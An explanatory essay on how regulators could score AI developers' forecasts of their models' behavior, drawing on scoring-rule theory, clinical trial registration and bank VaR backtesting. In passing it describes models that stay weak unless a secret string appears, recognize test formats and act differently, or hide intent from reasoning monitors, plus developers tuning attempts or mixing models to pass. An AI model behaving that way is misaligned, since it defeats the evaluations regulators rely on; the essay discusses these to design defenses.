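A regulator may not need to know whether Alder is an expert, as long as the regulator can avoid being harmed by bad forecasts. Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, analyze a decision maker who has a default action when there is no forecast. After a grace period, the decision maker dismisses the expert if following the forecasts has produced worse average results than the default would have. Until dismissed, the expert receives a fee and a small bonus that grows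 with the decision maker's gains. Over a long enough time, an ignorant expert can do almost no harm, while an informed one is nearly as useful as if the decision maker had known from the start that the expert was honest.

For Alder, the default might be close monitoring of every release, which the regulator relaxes when the forecasts suggest doing so is safe. If this leads to worse results than the default, the regulator stops using the forecasts. But the guarantee covers only long-run averages, so one disastrous release during the grace period could do more harm than years of good forecasts could offset.

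*At Least Do No Harm* (Sandroni, 2014) shows that, even with a single outcome, a regulator can also design incentives that reward informed experts for honesty and lead uninformed ones to repeat what the regulator already believed. Paying Alder in proportion to its lead over a baseline in Brier score has this effect if Alder wants only to maximize its expected payment. If Alder knows no more than the baseline, its best choice is to copy the baseline and earn nothing.

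In *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011) argue that an expert who knows a hidden probability is valuable only if that knowledge helps the decision maker who pays them choose better. They show that contracts can screen out ignorant experts if the decision maker rewards only valuable ones and can rule out enough of the possible truths.

### Which of these results apply to AI developers?

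Foster and Vohra's theorem poses little threat to a test based on a single release. It applies to a forecaster who learns the outcome after each forecast, but a test can require a developer to submit all its forecasts at once. The proof in their survey also assumes that the number of forecasts is much larger than the cube of the number of steps on the probability scale. With steps of ten percentage points, that means far more than 1,000 forecasts, whereas OpenAI registered 20. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, show that the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts, so halving it takes four times as many forecasts, and that no method can do better in general.

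A developer that knew nothing about its model could score well more easily if a regulator judged it only on calibration over many releases, because the developer would see each release's results before forecasting the next. It wouldn't need a sophisticated strategy, since forecasting the base rate would usually be enough.

Sandroni's theorem also applies to a single batch of forecasts, as the example with "50%" ten times shows, but only if the regulator insists on passing everyone who knows the truth and assumes nothing about how the results are related. If the regulator can ensure that the ten batches are independent, it can fail someone who wrote "50%" ten times when all ten exceed the limit, because that would happen only about once in 1,000 times if the forecasts were right.

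The theorems are also about verdicts, and a regulator can publish a score instead. Foster and Vohra say that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but can't establish whether one forecaster knows the truth. The best achievable score depends on how unpredictable the events are, which the judge doesn't know. But the judge can measure a developer's lead over a baseline without knowing that. A developer that knows no more than a good baseline can expect at best to tie with it, though it may sometimes win by luck.

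Forecasts of rates are even harder to fake. If the regulator draws 100,000 replies at random from the same traffic, the share the grader marks will be close to the true rate unless the behavior is very rare. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that someone who knows that outcomes are independent and share one fixed probability can learn that probability from the data without an expert. A regulator still benefits from a forecast because it wants to know the rate before release.

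Suppose the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000 per 100,000, and a forecast passes if it is within a factor of 1.5. A developer that guessed at random on a logarithmic scale would pass at most about 9% of the time. Copying GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 would have passed in about half of OpenAI's 20 categories. For forecasts like these, copying is a much bigger problem for a regulator than clever random guessing.

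## Can a developer make its own forecasts come true?

Unlike a weather forecaster, a developer can move the result toward its forecast. It can retrain its model, rewrite the instructions the model runs under, decide how hard to test it and sometimes choose the grader. Most scoring theory assumes that forecasters have no such influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person asking for the forecast can influence the event.

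### Predictably bad scores as well as predictably good

Suppose Alder can set q, the chance that its model invents a rule in a given reply, to 1%, 50% or 99%, and always forecasts q correctly. Its expected Brier score is then q(1 − q). Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change the chance of rain, Alder can choose q.

| Chance of an invented rule | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected lead over a baseline that says 1% |
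|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.96 |

Alder gets the same Brier score for a model that almost always invents rules as for one that almost never does, and a much worse score for a model that does so half the time. The logarithmic score follows the same pattern, with an expected penalty of 0.06 for each of the first two models and 0.69 for the third.

Subtracting a baseline's score stops developers from gaining by copying old rates, but it makes this problem worse. Alder's expected lead is the square of the baseline's error. If the baseline repeats the previous model's rate of 1%, Alder gains nothing by keeping the rate there and gains the most by raising it to 99%. It gains from any change the baseline misses, good or bad.

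A similar problem can arise when a company lets employees bet on whether a product launch will succeed, since anyone who bets against the launch gains from sabotaging it. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, worked out which proper scoring rules never reward such behavior. With n forecasters, using these rules can cost the organizer on the order of n times as much as an ordinary scheme.

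### Ways to steer the result

Turner's *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* said a benefit of a strict forecasting test is that it would push developers toward more predictable models. A reader replied that a developer could train its model to favor common word pairs, then take its forecasts from a table of those pairs. Turner thought this would badly hurt the model's performance. Another reader raised a subtler version, in which the model becomes predictable only on the kinds of prompts the test is likely to contain. For example, Alder could train its model to answer short, plainly worded tax questions with one cautious template. Its forecasts for such questions would be very accurate, but they would not help predict how the model responds when a user pastes in three years of bank statements.

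A model that behaved regularly everywhere would be a real improvement, so the judge needs to find out how far the regularity extends. If Alder forecasts well on the expected kinds of prompts and badly on others, it may have tuned the model for the test. (The other prompts may also just be harder, which a baseline would help to show.)

A third reader compared Turner's test to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and made the cars run cleaner during them. The reader imagined a model that is very dumb unless the prompt starts with a secret string. The government doesn't have the string, so it would see only the dumb version, which the developer could easily predict. Alder might not need a secret string. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recognized conventional tests largely from obvious cues in their format, such as exam-style questions or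 a request to produce a file called solution.py. A model could learn to respond differently to such cues without anyone at the company intending it.

A developer can make its forecast of a capability score come true by adjusting its elicitation effort, such as the number of attempts the model gets at each problem. Suppose the model solves each accountancy problem in 20% of attempts, and a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the score is 20% with one attempt, 36% with two, 49% with three, 59% with four and 67% with five. Alder could forecast 60%, add attempts until the score reaches 59%, and stop. If it wanted the model to look weak, it could forecast 35% and stop after two attempts, at 36%.

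A company that runs several models can also mix them. If one version of Alder's model invents rules in 1% of replies and another in 9%, sending a quarter of the traffic to the second gives an overall rate of exactly 3%. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows that mixing can defeat safety rules too. For example, a rule might allow bad answers in up to 5% of English replies and 5% of Spanish replies. A model with rates of 8% in English and 0% in Spanish would fail, and so would a model with the reverse. But splitting the traffic evenly between them gives 4% in each language, which passes even though neither model has improved.

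Developers have the most room to steer results when they forecast behavior after release, because they run the product while the judge is measuring it. A new filter can change a rate within hours. If Alder forecast 40 invented rules per 100,000 replies and sees 80, cutting the rate to 40 helps users and improves Alder's score. But if it sees 10, a fix that lowers the rate to 5 would raise its ratio error from 4 to 8, so Alder would score better by delaying the fix until the measurement window closes.

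The developer may also control the grader. Williams and colleagues freeze the grading instructions before making the forecasts, which prevents late changes but doesn't show that the grader is accurate. If Alder's grader missed every invented rule, the forecast and the result would both be zero, and Alder would get a perfect score.

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 show no sign that the company adjusted how often the model showed the predicted behaviors to match them. If it had, it would be very unlikely to have missed the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21.

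### Forecasts that change what they predict

A developer can affect the result by announcing its forecast, even if it never changes the model afterward. Its staff might treat the forecast as a target, or a regulator might respond by demanding a filter. Researchers call this performative prediction.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, modeled the case where a forecast acts as a target, two years before proposing prediction evaluations. In the model, a forecast pulls the true chance part of the way toward itself:

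new chance = α × forecast + (1 − α) × original chance

Suppose the Spanish batch has a 20% chance of exceeding the limit, and α is 0.3. If Alder forecasts 20%, the chance stays at 20% and Alder's expected Brier score is 0.16. If Alder forecasts 0%, the chance falls to 14% and its expected score is 0.14. The false forecast scores better because making the event more predictable lowers the expected score by more than the forecast's error raises it.

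Exaggerating improves a developer's score even when its forecast has only a weak effect on the outcome. With an α of 0.1, Alder's best forecast for any event with an original chance below about 5.6% is "never". The logarithmic score's infinite penalty rules out "never", but the score still rewards forecasting too low. Chan proved that in this model no strictly proper rule makes the honest forecast the best one, unless the event is certain, impossible or exactly 50% likely. Forecasters can also do better by hedging when an extreme forecast would make the result less predictable, as in an election where a sure winner's supporters stay home.

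Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that the problem is general. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the forecast is out. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, they also derived a limit on how wrong it can be:

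error ≤ influence × distance of the forecast from 50%

Influence, called α in Chan's model, is the most that the true chance of an event can move for each point of change in the forecast. With an influence of 0.1, the forecast's error can't exceed 5 percentage points. An error that large may be tolerable for an event with a chance near 50%, but it is far too large for a judge who needs to tell a 1% risk from a 5% one.

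For yes-or-no events, a judge who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence over the outcome can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. But such a rule would be impractical, because a forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake on forecasts near 67% and only a few cents on forecasts near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can remove the error in this way.

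Sometimes any of several forecasts would be correct if published. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that forecasts the probability of a bank run, and whose readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct. A forecaster would expect a Brier score of 0.09 from either 10% or 90%, so the score provides no reason to choose 10%, which is better for the bank.

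In other cases, no forecast can come true. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always works. As Boeken and colleagues explain, a high forecast then prevents the outbreak and a low one allows it, so every forecast is wrong. Alder would have the same problem if the regulator demanded an effective filter whenever Alder forecast a high rate. The solution is to ask Alder for two forecasts, one for the model with the filter and one without it.

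### Scoring forecasts that guide a decision

Asking for a forecast for each option also lets a forecaster gain by steering the regulator's choice, because the judge sees only the result of the chosen option. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, recounts an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one option has a 50% chance of a good outcome and the other has a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker picks the better option, and the forecaster expects a logarithmic penalty of 0.69. If the forecaster claims the better option has only a 20% chance, the decision maker picks the worse one, and the expected penalty falls to 0.56.

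Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fully solve this problem if there is one forecaster and the decision maker always picks the option that looks best. The decision maker could sometimes pick an option at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being checked against a result. A regulator that did this would occasionally approve the release of a model it believes to be dangerous. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for each option's consequences. Test results could serve as the proxy for AI models, since a regulator can run its test batches on a model whether or not it approves the release.

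Another approach is to give the forecaster a stake in a good outcome. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an option and forecasts its result. If the decision maker pays according to the Brier score, the expert will recommend an option that is certain to end badly over a better one with an uncertain result. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment that doesn't distort the recommendation can strictly encourage honesty about only one feature of the outcome, the option's average value to the decision maker. The payments that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's success. For Alder, this could mean a payment that gets smaller as its model causes more harm, but someone would have to put a price on the harm.

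Hudson proposes having two or more forecasters compete, subtracting the average score of the others from each one's score. Steering the decision toward a predictable outcome then helps all of them equally, so none gains an advantage. In a small artificial environment, training models to compete this way also removed manipulative behavior they had already learned. But the main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If Alder secretly changed its model, it would gain on its rivals just as it would on an outdated baseline. Two teams within Alder would have more similar information, but they might not truly compete because they work for the same company.

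For forecasts of rates, the judge can remove the reward for predictability more directly. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities that actually applied once the forecast was out. If the grader marks a share r of N independent replies and the forecast was p, one such estimate is

penalty = (p − r)² − r(1 − r) ÷ (N − 1)

The second term removes the part of the error that comes from chance. An honest forecast now has an expected penalty of zero whether the rate is 1%, 50% or 99%. Exaggerating no longer helps either. In the example with the 20% chance, if the judge could observe the event many times, a forecast of "never" would have an expected penalty of 0.02, while the honest forecast would have a penalty of zero. Alder would no longer benefit from making its model more predictable, though the score still wouldn't give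 it a reason to make the model safer.

### When approval is worth more than the score

So far, the forecaster has cared only about the score, but a developer also wants to release its model. Suppose the regulator approves any model with a forecast misbehavior rate of 1% or less, and Alder knows that its model's true rate is 5%. Forecasting 1% adds (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016 to Alder's expected Brier penalty per case. If the regulator charged $1 million for each point of the average penalty, the lie would cost Alder $1,600 on average. If approval were worth $10 million to Alder, the regulator would have to charge more than $6.25 billion per point to make the lie unprofitable. Under the logarithmic score, the lie adds 0.041 to the expected penalty, about 26 times as much, but at $1 million per point that is only about $41,000.

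*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows how a payment can cancel such a stake. In its example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is likely, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. To get an honest forecast, the mayor should pay the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. The regulator would therefore have to charge Alder $10 million for approval, in addition to scoring its forecast. If the regulator underestimated the value of approval by $4 million, Alder could still gain up to $4 million by lying, and Alder knows the value better than the regulator does. Alder might also refuse to take part unless the regulator compensated it or made forecasts compulsory.

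A regulator could instead follow Chan's suggestion to pay forecasters a flat fee regardless of accuracy, audit them, and penalize any who misreported what they believed. An audit of Alder might find evidence, in internal messages and test logs, that its staff expected a rate of 5%. If the chance of finding it were 25%, the fine would have to exceed $40 million to outweigh the $10 million gain. Chan's result assumes that bigger lies are more likely to fail an audit, but Chan concedes that a false forecast can look as plausible as a true one.

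It may be simpler not to base approval on the forecast. Singh and colleagues describe a scheme in which the developer pays an entry fee for a license whose value depends on its test results, so the regulator doesn't have to ask what the developer believes. Suppose the fee is $1 million, and Alder can earn $5 million from its license if 100 randomly chosen replies contain no invented rules, but nothing otherwise. If 1% of all its replies contain invented rules, the sample has a 37% chance of being clean, so the license is worth $1.83 million on average and Alder should pay the fee. If the rate is 5%, the chance is 0.6% and the license is worth only about $30,000, so Alder should stay out.

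Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind can attract every compliant developer and deter every noncompliant one only if every mixture of failing models also counts as failing. The rule with separate limits for English and Spanish doesn't meet this condition. The scheme also assumes that developers act on expected profit and that the regulator can control what a license is worth.

### Which defenses help?

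Steering is harder if the developer has to finalize its system before anyone chooses the questions. The regulator would copy Alder's model, standing instructions, filters and rule for dividing traffic between models before drawing the test. For capability tests, it could also set the tools and time limit, and publish the scores for every number of attempts from one to five so that Alder couldn't choose when to stop.

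Freezing the model after release would prevent useful repairs. The regulator could instead keep the original version and run it on users' later conversations, much as OpenAI did when it simulated GPT-5.4 again after launch. The regulator would score Alder on the version it had made forecasts about, so Alder could repair the live version without a penalty. This would work only if the simulation were realistic enough.

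A freeze doesn't stop Alder from tuning its model in advance for the tests it expects. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose planning AI audits as security games, in which a defender with limited resources commits to a random schedule and an attacker responds to it. The U.S. Federal Air Marshals Service has used such methods. If the regulator can test only two of ten subjects and always tests the same two, Alder can neglect the other eight. If it picks two at random, each subject has a 20% chance of being tested, so Alder would lose money on average by neglecting a subject if the penalty were more than five times what it saved. More dangerous subjects should have a higher chance of selection. Kim and colleagues offer this as a research direction and report no trials on AI models.

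The random tests also have to look like ordinary use, or the model may recognize them. Real conversations are better for this than exam questions, but Alder could train its model on any public collection, including WildChat. A regulator would need conversations that Alder hadn't seen.

Outside graders who don't know the forecasts have no reason to let borderline cases pass. They should also check some of the replies that the automatic grader cleared, since an error that affects the forecast and the result equally won't show up in the score. This matters most for deception, which OpenAI's grader looks for in the model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may learn to obscure their intent, in which case the forecast and the measured rate could both be too low and still agree.

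The regulator could also set a separate safety limit, refusing any model with a measured misbehavior rate above 2%, however accurate the forecast. This would exclude the model that misbehaves 99% of the time and greatly reduce the reward for secret changes. With a baseline of 1%, Alder could gain an expected lead of at most 0.01² = 0.0001 per reply by moving to another permitted rate, compared with 0.96 for raising the rate to 99%.

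Finally, the regulator could score forecasts by people who can't change the model, such as outsiders. But outsiders also lack inside knowledge, so their scores would measure how predictable the model is, not how well Alder understands it. Alder's evaluation staff would be a compromise if the company kept them apart from its engineers, though any who owned company stock would still gain from approval.

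A prediction market would give each forecaster less influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a market's forecast will be close to an honest one if each trader has only a small weight in it. But their result covers only influence that works through the forecast itself. If Alder's engineers could trade, one of them could bet on a high misbehavior rate and then cause it, the kind of sabotage Shi and colleagues warned about.

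## What happened when medicine and banking registered and scored forecasts?

Like AI developers, drug researchers and banks gain from favorable results and know more about their work than the people who check it. Since about 2000, researchers running large medical trials have had to register what they will measure. Bank supervisors have gone further, grading banks since the late 1990s on daily forecasts of their own losses. Evidence from both fields suggests that such rules can change behavior, but that people find ways around them.

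### What registration fixes in advance

Researchers register a clinical trial by listing its planned outcomes in a dated entry in a public database. They name one of these the primary outcome, the result the trial mainly exists to measure. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures 14 unrelated outcomes. By the usual statistical standard, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, so the chance of at least one such result is about 30%. A researcher who could choose the primary outcome after seeing the results could then report that result as a success. A developer that forecast 20 types of misbehavior could likewise announce only the three it forecast best.

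A useful registration of Alder's forecasts would contain:

- **The outcome.** "The share of replies that cite a nonexistent rule, 7 to 21 days after release" is specific enough, but "accuracy on tax questions" isn't.
- **The analysis plan.** This includes the scoring formula, the baseline, the treatment of missing data and the margin that counts as a win.
- **A log of amendments.** Each entry needs a date and a reason, and the old version has to stay visible. OpenAI kept both sets of its GPT-5.4 forecasts, so readers can see what the revision changed.

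If Alder doesn't want competitors or its own engineers to see the forecasts before the test, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast file, a short string of characters computed from its contents. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different hash, so when Alder later releases the file, anyone can check that it is the original. The file should include some random text, or outsiders could hash likely forecasts until one matched. The judge also has to limit Alder to one hash. Otherwise Alder could publish one for every possible set of answers and later reveal only the set that was right.

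An AI developer has to freeze more than a drug researcher does, because small changes to the test can change the result.

| What to freeze | How a change could affect Alder's result |
|---|---|
| Model version | A late round of training alters the model's behavior without altering its name |
| Prompts and standing instructions | Adding "say so if you are unsure" reduces the number of invented rules |
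| Tools | A model that can search a database of tax law has less need to guess |
| Sampling settings | More randomness, or a higher limit on length, gives the model more chances to go wrong |
| Grader | A new grading model lets garbled versions of real rules pass |
| Exclusion rules | If 1,000 replies include 30 invented rules and 400 refusals, the rate is 3% with the refusals counted and 5% without them |

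### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) give figures on registration in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, which covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the NHLBI, a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

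None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, and all the later ones had. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to present those as their main results, between 12 and 14 of the later trials would have reported a success, about the same share as before 2000. Losing the freedom to choose outcomes could therefore explain the whole drop, though this doesn't prove that it did.

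Registration began for all the trials at once, so nobody can separate its effect from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't show cause. They rule out some other explanations, such as later treatments generally being compared with stronger alternatives, because about 60% of the trials in both periods compared the treatment with a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the NHLBI had become more involved in running the trials.

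In their list of trials, the type of primary outcome also changed. It was something like artery width, blood pressure or weight in 16 of the 30 earlier trials, but in only 4 of the 25 later ones. The rest measured deaths, heart attacks and similar events, which may be harder for a drug to affect. The change doesn't explain the whole drop, since even among trials that measured such events, the number with a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

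Also, 12 of the later trials had funding before 1997, the year of the law that created the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. Researchers must have registered those trials after they were under way. Like OpenAI's April forecasts, the registrations show what the researchers had settled on before publishing, but not what they had planned at the start.

### Registered trials that switched outcomes anyway

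Registration does little if nobody compares the published paper with the registered plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They looked for the plan as it stood before the trial began, using the registry's archive of old entries where necessary.

They found unexplained discrepancies in 58 of the trials (87%). The researchers had planned 97 primary outcomes in total and correctly reported 74 of them. Another 4 appeared in the papers but not as primary outcomes, and 19 didn't appear at all. The papers also contained an average of 5.4 new outcomes each that the researchers hadn't identified as new. All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that lets researchers change outcomes as long as they disclose the change and give a reason, so honest changes didn't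 count against anyone. (Goldacre's team added two outcomes to its own study after writing the plan, and disclosed them.)

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23, and two of the five journals rejected every letter they received. Editors at one journal replied that they use their own judgment about which outcomes to report.

*COMPare* had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so it can't show whether registration reduced switching. It also didn't try to establish why researchers switched. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that switching favored significant results in about half of the trials where reviewers could check. But *COMPare* does show that publishing a plan doesn't ensure that researchers follow it. The team took one to seven hours to check each trial, and AI evaluations with many prompts, tools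 and settings could take longer. A regulator that wants developers to follow their registered plans has to pay someone to read them and be able to insist on corrections.

### When journals decide before seeing the results

Some journals go further and accept a paper before the researchers collect any data. In this format, called a registered report, reviewers judge the question and the methods, and if they approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever it finds. *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) explains that researchers can then make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's permission. They can still add analyses they think of later. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

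*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

But the two groups also differed in other ways. *Positive result rates in psychology* (Scheel, 2019) reports a slightly smaller version of the analysis, in which nearly two thirds of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, while none of the ordinary papers did. Researchers may choose to repeat a study because they doubt it. Leaving out the repeats raised the success rate for registered reports to 54%, still far below that of the ordinary papers. But researchers also choose the format, and they may use it for ideas they are less sure of.

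A registered report also changes two things at once, since it fixes the plan and guarantees publication. Studies of ordinary registration, which has no such guarantee, suggest that the guarantee matters. *Study preregistration* (2026) lists comparisons in psychology that found much smaller gaps, such as 64% of registered studies with positive results against 79% of others. Another comparison, which excluded registered reports, found about 68% in both groups. A developer that registers its forecasts but publishes the scores only when they are good is like a researcher with ordinary registration. The regulator should therefore commit before the test to publishing the score.

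None of this evidence is about forecasting skill, because medical researchers register what they will measure and psychologists usually register only which effects they expect to find. In *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research*, Smith, Zheng and Gelman point out that reviewers usually grade such predictions only as right or wrong. They propose measuring how far off the predictions were, then subtracting the error the same forecasting method makes on held-back parts of its original data. Suppose Alder's method typically misses by 3 points on held-back questions from its initial tests and by 8 points on the regulator's new batches. Subtracting the 3 points due to the method's own weakness leaves 5, which reflect how much the new batches differ from the old tests.

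### Banks forecast their own losses

Banking is a closer precedent, because supervisors grade banks on numerical forecasts of their own losses. A large bank that trades stocks, bonds and currencies calculates its value at risk, or VaR, every day. If its one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, it is forecasting a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million in one day. A day with a larger loss is called an exception.

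Banks have a reason to keep these numbers low, because supervisors multiplied a bank's ten-day VaR to decide how much capital it had to hold. Capital is money from the bank's owners that can absorb losses. To discourage understatement, the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) introduced a test with green, yellow and red zones. The committee is a group of bank supervisors from many countries that agrees on standards, which its members put into national law.

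Supervisors count the exceptions over the last 250 trading days, or about a year. A bank with accurate forecasts should average 2.5. Up to four exceptions put a bank in the green zone, with no increase in its capital multiplier. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier normally rises with each exception. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the increase is essentially automatic. A bank with a ten-day VaR of $100 million would have needed $300 million of capital in the green zone, $340 million after five exceptions and $400 million after ten.

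### How often does an honest bank get a yellow light?

If a bank's VaR is accurate and the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For k = 0, this is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. Adding the chances for zero through four gives 89.2%, so an honest bank has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone, nearly all of it for the yellow. That is about one year in nine. Over ten separate years, the bank has a 68% chance of leaving the green zone at least once.

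The next table uses the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The last column is for a bank whose losses exceed its VaR on 3% of days, three times as often as it claims.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier in the current standard | Chance if the bank is accurate | Chance if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
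| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 2.7% | 13.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

The Basel Committee rejected a single pass mark because none works well. If supervisors failed every bank with five or more exceptions, they would wrongly fail one accurate bank in nine and still pass 44% of banks whose true exception rate was 2%. If they failed only banks with ten or more, they would pass 78% of banks whose true rate was 3%. In the yellow zone, the bank must show that its model is sound, and a supervisor can waive the surcharge if it does.

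The bank has to document and explain every exception. The Basel Committee distinguishes errors in the bank's systems, such as a foreign office misreporting its positions, from imprecise models, bad luck and trades made during the day. System errors are the most serious. An AI regulator could ask for a similar diagnosis. The miss on calculator hacking, for instance, came mostly from the software around GPT-5.4, so it was closer to a misreported position than to bad luck.

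### Some banks overstated their risk

The traffic-light test penalizes a bank for too many exceptions but never for too few. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) examined 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks. Accurate forecasts would have produced about 74 exceptions, but the banks had 2. They estimate that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%.

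Banks may have overstated their risk partly to avoid penalties, but Pérignon and colleagues emphasize extreme caution and a mistake in combining risks. Losses in one part of a bank tend to coincide with gains in another, so adding up each department's VaR gives too high a total. Banks overstated their risk even though it was costly, because a higher VaR meant a higher capital requirement. A judge therefore shouldn't assume that forecasters will err only in their own favor.

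A proper score would have penalized the overstatement. For a 99% limit on losses, one such score is

penalty = VaR + 100 × (the amount by which the loss exceeds the VaR)

This is a one-sided version of the interval score, so forecasters again score best by reporting their honest estimate. It also reflects the size of a loss, whereas a count treats losses of $11 million and $1 billion as one exception each.

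### Banks short of capital understated it

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, found the opposite problem. They studied 497 quarterly observations from 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. Accurate forecasts would have produced about 0.63 exceptions per quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54. Judged by that overall average alone, the banks seemed well calibrated and slightly cautious.

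The average hides how much less reliable the banks' forecasts were during the financial crisis from 2007 to 2009, when supervisors most needed them. The banks had 1.52 exceptions per quarter in that period, compared with 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013.

The crisis surprised everyone, so a jump in exceptions doesn't prove banks were cheating. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital at the start of a quarter was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions over the following quarter, more than twice the average number. A bank that takes more risk when it is short of capital should report a higher VaR, so risk-taking alone wouldn't cause extra exceptions.

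Understating VaR could benefit a bank because it reduces the capital requirement immediately, while the surcharge comes only after losses have happened, if they happen at all. A bank that expects to raise money more easily next year may accept the risk of a later surcharge. Begley and colleagues found that the effect was stronger after a bank's stock had done badly, when raising money is hardest. They also found that reported VaR responded less to recent market swings when capital was low, which suggests that banks used their freedom to choose assumptions about volatility.

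The surcharge may have weakened banks' incentive to be honest. Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank that has crossed the line already faces much of the extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose from further exceptions. Turbulent markets may explain part of the difference, because they produce exceptions in clusters and banks that have just crossed the line have had more exceptions recently. However, the main link between low capital and later exceptions held up when Begley and colleagues controlled for earlier exceptions.

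An AI developer could face the same temptation. If approval depends on a low forecast and the penalty comes after release, a developer that is running out of money or falling behind its rivals has the most reason to forecast too low. Its good record from years without that pressure would then be a poor guide to whether its latest forecast is reliable.

### Changing what counts

Banks could also pass by testing their models against the wrong figures. According to Frésard and Pérignon (2010), many banks used profits that included customers' fees and income from trades made during the day, though VaR covers neither. Suppose a bank with a VaR of $10 million loses $11 million on its investments and earns $2 million in fees. The fees reduce its total loss to $9 million, so it records no exception. Frésard and Pérignon found that including such income can lead supervisors to accept a faulty model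 and can significantly reduce a bank's required capital.

A bank can also change its forecasting method. In 2012, one of JPMorgan's offices suffered very large trading losses while the bank was using a new VaR method for it. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports that the bank then used its 2011 method to restate the office's VaR as $129 million, well above the figure it had first published. A supervisor can guard against such changes by requiring the bank to run the old method alongside the new one for a while, and a regulator could ask the same of a developer that replaces its simulation software.

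The Basel Committee's current standard, *Internal models approach*, closes some of these gaps. It keeps the 250 days and the same zones, though yellow is now called amber. Supervisors count exceptions twice and use the higher total. One count uses actual profits and losses without fees, and the other uses what the bank would have gained or lost if it had kept the previous day's investments unchanged. The second count is like scoring Alder on the frozen version of its model even after Alder has repaired the live one. A day with missing data also counts as an exception, so a bank can't avoid exceptions by losing records.

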